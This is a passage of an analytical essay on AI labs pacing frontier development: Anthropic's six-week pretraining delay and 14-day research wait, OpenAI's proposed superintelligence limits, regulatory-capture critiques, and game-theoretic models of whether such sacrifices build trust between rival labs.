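On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment, and that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

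Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. A delay can also help rivals judge a lab's intentions, because it hurts a lab that wants speed more than it hurts a patient one. But an opportunistic lab would refuse to delay only if it expected to lose more from the delay than it would gain from being trusted. A six-week delay in pretraining is probably much too short for that.

Anthropic may also lose less than six weeks. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be using the time to refine them. If chips are 60% as valuable to Anthropic when it uses them for other work, it loses the equivalent of only 2.4 weeks in a six-week delay, but a rival cannot see that percentage.

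Another commenter noted that a six-week delay would end at about the time the new Congress takes its seats. A third replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that someone inside the company would expose a fake delay. That is plausible, because many employees would know about a large training run. METR's staff could also notice one, and a statement from them would do more to convince a rival than the essay.

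Anthropic also had commercial reasons to wait. Better security would protect its business, because stolen weights would help its competitors. It had just raised enough money from its share sale to make a short delay easier to afford. It could also end the delay early, though it could not recover the time already lost.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. ABC News doesn't attribute the rise to the delay, and investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter or reacted to something else. Still, the rise is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders will react badly to any mention of restraint.

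爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, reports that Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical employees from core capabilities work to security, and planned to move more than 100 others, including several senior team leaders, to safety-related projects. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Like a delay, moving researchers sets back a racing lab more than a patient one. Anthropic can move them back, but their colleagues would notice, and rivals trying to recruit them might too.

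Anthropic made any extension of its six-week delay depend on its own progress on safety, not on whether other labs paused. A competitor that stopped in December would therefore have gained no promise that Anthropic would stay stopped. In the earlier example, by contrast, a lab pauses first for a tenth of the contest, then keeps pausing if its rival joins and returns to racing if it doesn't. Six weeks would be a tenth of a race with about 14 months left.

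### Fourteen days or ninety

Under the second measure announced on November 30, Anthropic will not use any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for research meant to make future models more capable for 14 days after training it. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.

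Dario Amodei offered to wait 14 days per generation of Anthropic's models. For legislation, he proposed a much longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could increase substantially. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. If Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control of its AI and makes no progress during each wait, as Häggström assumes, the delays would add up to 84 days. At 60 to 90 days per generation, they would add up to 360 to 540 days.

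Even 84 days overstates the setback, because Anthropic can continue its research with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the previous model does, a wait of *w* days sets the company back by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. The table gives the setback for three values of *s*.

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | Setback from a 14-day wait | From a 60-day wait | From a 90-day wait |
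|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

One advantage of the wait is that a lab gives up little progress when each model is only slightly better at research than the last, and the most when research is accelerating sharply, which is when Amodei thinks slowing down matters most. A lab that hoped to race through recursive self-improvement would therefore dislike the wait more than a lab that didn't.

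However, Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research is meant to improve capabilities. A project to make a model more reliable could count as safety work or product development. Read literally, the promise also doesn't cover unfinished versions of a model that researchers try out during training. Employees with access to internal usage records could check whether the company keeps its word, and embedded evaluators might be able to, but competitors could not. Anthropic also described the wait as an experiment, so it could end the wait without breaking a promise.

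The gap between 14 days and 90 fits a reciprocating lab, which would accept a long wait if its rivals had to do the same, but only a short wait alone. It would equally fit an opportunistic lab, which could safely recommend 90 days while doubting that Congress would act.

### How rivals responded

OpenAI answered within hours but did not adopt a waiting period. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows. They said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*), and called this a commitment that every frontier lab should be willing to make.

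It is close to a conditional pause pledge but has no testable threshold. OpenAI suggested that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, might help define one. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Developers already calculate perplexity, and it tends to fall steadily as models grow.

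Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare across labs and doesn't fully capture what models gain from reasoning step by step. A lab could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity and still build a much more capable system. OpenAI's published figures came from its internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a TechCrunch report on this, adds that the proposal did not mention a role for government or explain how anyone would enforce it.

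Altman also took OpenAI's employees through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information. Its article, *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, predicted that getting all the frontier developers to agree would be difficult. To show that it was serious, OpenAI pointed to its September halt, which it said had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged such disadvantages.

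By early December both companies had stopped some training, but neither had done so because the other did. Their halts did not have to overlap, and neither company had offered to extend its own if the other joined. No other lab was reported to have matched Anthropic's wait or its delay.

Chinese labs showed no sign of following the Americans. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of moment. The one modest development was between governments. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help in an emergency, but it wouldn't show either country how fast the other's labs are moving.

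### The suspicion of regulatory capture

Critics of the pledges often suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would hurt its competitors. Dave Karpf (2026) makes this case in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He thinks Amodei is sincere, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He points out that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

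Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, rejects the suspicion of hidden motives. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he writes that everyone he knows who signed the statement is sincere, and he suspects that some critics would rather not face the possibility that the danger is real. He may be right about the signatories, but Karpf's argument doesn't depend on anyone lying, because sincere people can still prefer rules that suit their employer.

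The details of the November proposal are better evidence. Amodei asked for nearly the opposite of what a company seeking protection would normally want, which is a single federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. He wants states to be free to go beyond federal law in most areas, and he says complying with the federal law should not protect AI companies from liability. He also wants the law to block training or deployment when a model crosses a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A 60- to 90-day wait would most disadvantage the lab that gains most from automated research, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic gains a great deal.

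However, an established company can usually afford mandatory tests and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. Supporting a bill also doesn't bind a company unless the bill passes. If Congress enacted Amodei's proposals, they would constrain Anthropic in a way that none of its voluntary steps has, so his lobbying may eventually matter more to rivals than the six-week delay does.

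Karpf also doubts that evaluators will stay independent without government backing. Bank supervisors have power, he says, because the law requires banks to admit them. He has seen entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000 a year, and expects that evaluators earning a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its work there, which answers part of his objection, but its staff could still hope for jobs at the company.

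*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes Amodei's strategy more than his motives. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that this encourages other labs to race too, and that the practices are still woefully inadequate. He also questions Amodei's evidence that good practices attract recruits, since candidates have to fit Anthropic's culture and may praise its safety practices whether or not they care about them.

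Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. A rival judging the six-week delay faces the same difficulty, because Anthropic may have had little choice if its security really was too weak to start.

### Stopping alone

Häggström thinks Anthropic should do far more than slow down. He earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, when the only safe course was to stop. After reading the second essay, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. In his view, a company on track to destroy the world must delay that outcome whether or not its competitors do.

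Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published replies. Amodei also rejects it and considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

A comment on StanislavKrym's post argues against stopping alone. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds the most powerful AI first, but only a 60% chance if a less careful lab does. Stopping would then make disaster more likely if the others carried on. Suppose also that a general halt would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and that *q* is the probability that Anthropic's stopping would lead the others to stop too. Stopping then gives a 60% + 35%*q* chance of a good outcome, which exceeds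 80% only if *q* is above 57%.

Häggström would dispute the 80%, and at 65% the required *q* falls to 14%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous Anthropic's own work is. The rest is about whether a lab can persuade its rivals by making a sacrifice first, and the autumn provided little evidence on that. OpenAI followed Anthropic in admitting evaluators, but no lab followed it in delaying a training run.

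### Whether small steps add up

The best defence of the autumn's modest measures is that they give labs a way to start building trust. Kydd's work on reassurance supports this, and Schulman said in his comment on the July statement that he wanted labs to start designing coordination mechanisms without waiting for the government. A lab that has delayed one training run has also gained practice in doing so and learned what its staff and investors will tolerate.

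Suppose a rival thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be reciprocating or opportunistic. It expects a reciprocating lab to make a sacrifice like the six-week delay 60% of the time, and an opportunistic lab to do so 40% of the time, for the publicity. Seeing one such sacrifice would raise its confidence that Anthropic is reciprocating from 50% to 60%. Two would raise it to 69% and three to 77%, just above the 75% that a reciprocating rival needs to pause.

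That works only if the acts are independent. If a wish to impress Congress would lead an opportunistic lab to make all three sacrifices or none, the second and third add no evidence, and the rival's confidence stays at 60%. Several of the autumn's steps came shortly before an election or a new Congress, so a cautious rival should treat them as fewer separate pieces of evidence than they appear to be. A delay made when nobody in Washington was watching would be stronger evidence.

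A pledge's credibility also depends on how much is at stake. One of StanislavKrym's commenters argued that Amodei would not fake a pause now, because faking one would throw away Anthropic's reputation for a very minor gain, but made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. This argument is a good reason to believe that the six-week delay is real, but it gives little reason to expect another when the stakes are highest. In the two-stage game, an opportunistic lab behaves well in the first stage whenever that stage holds less than about 43% of the stakes, and six weeks of pretraining probably holds far less.
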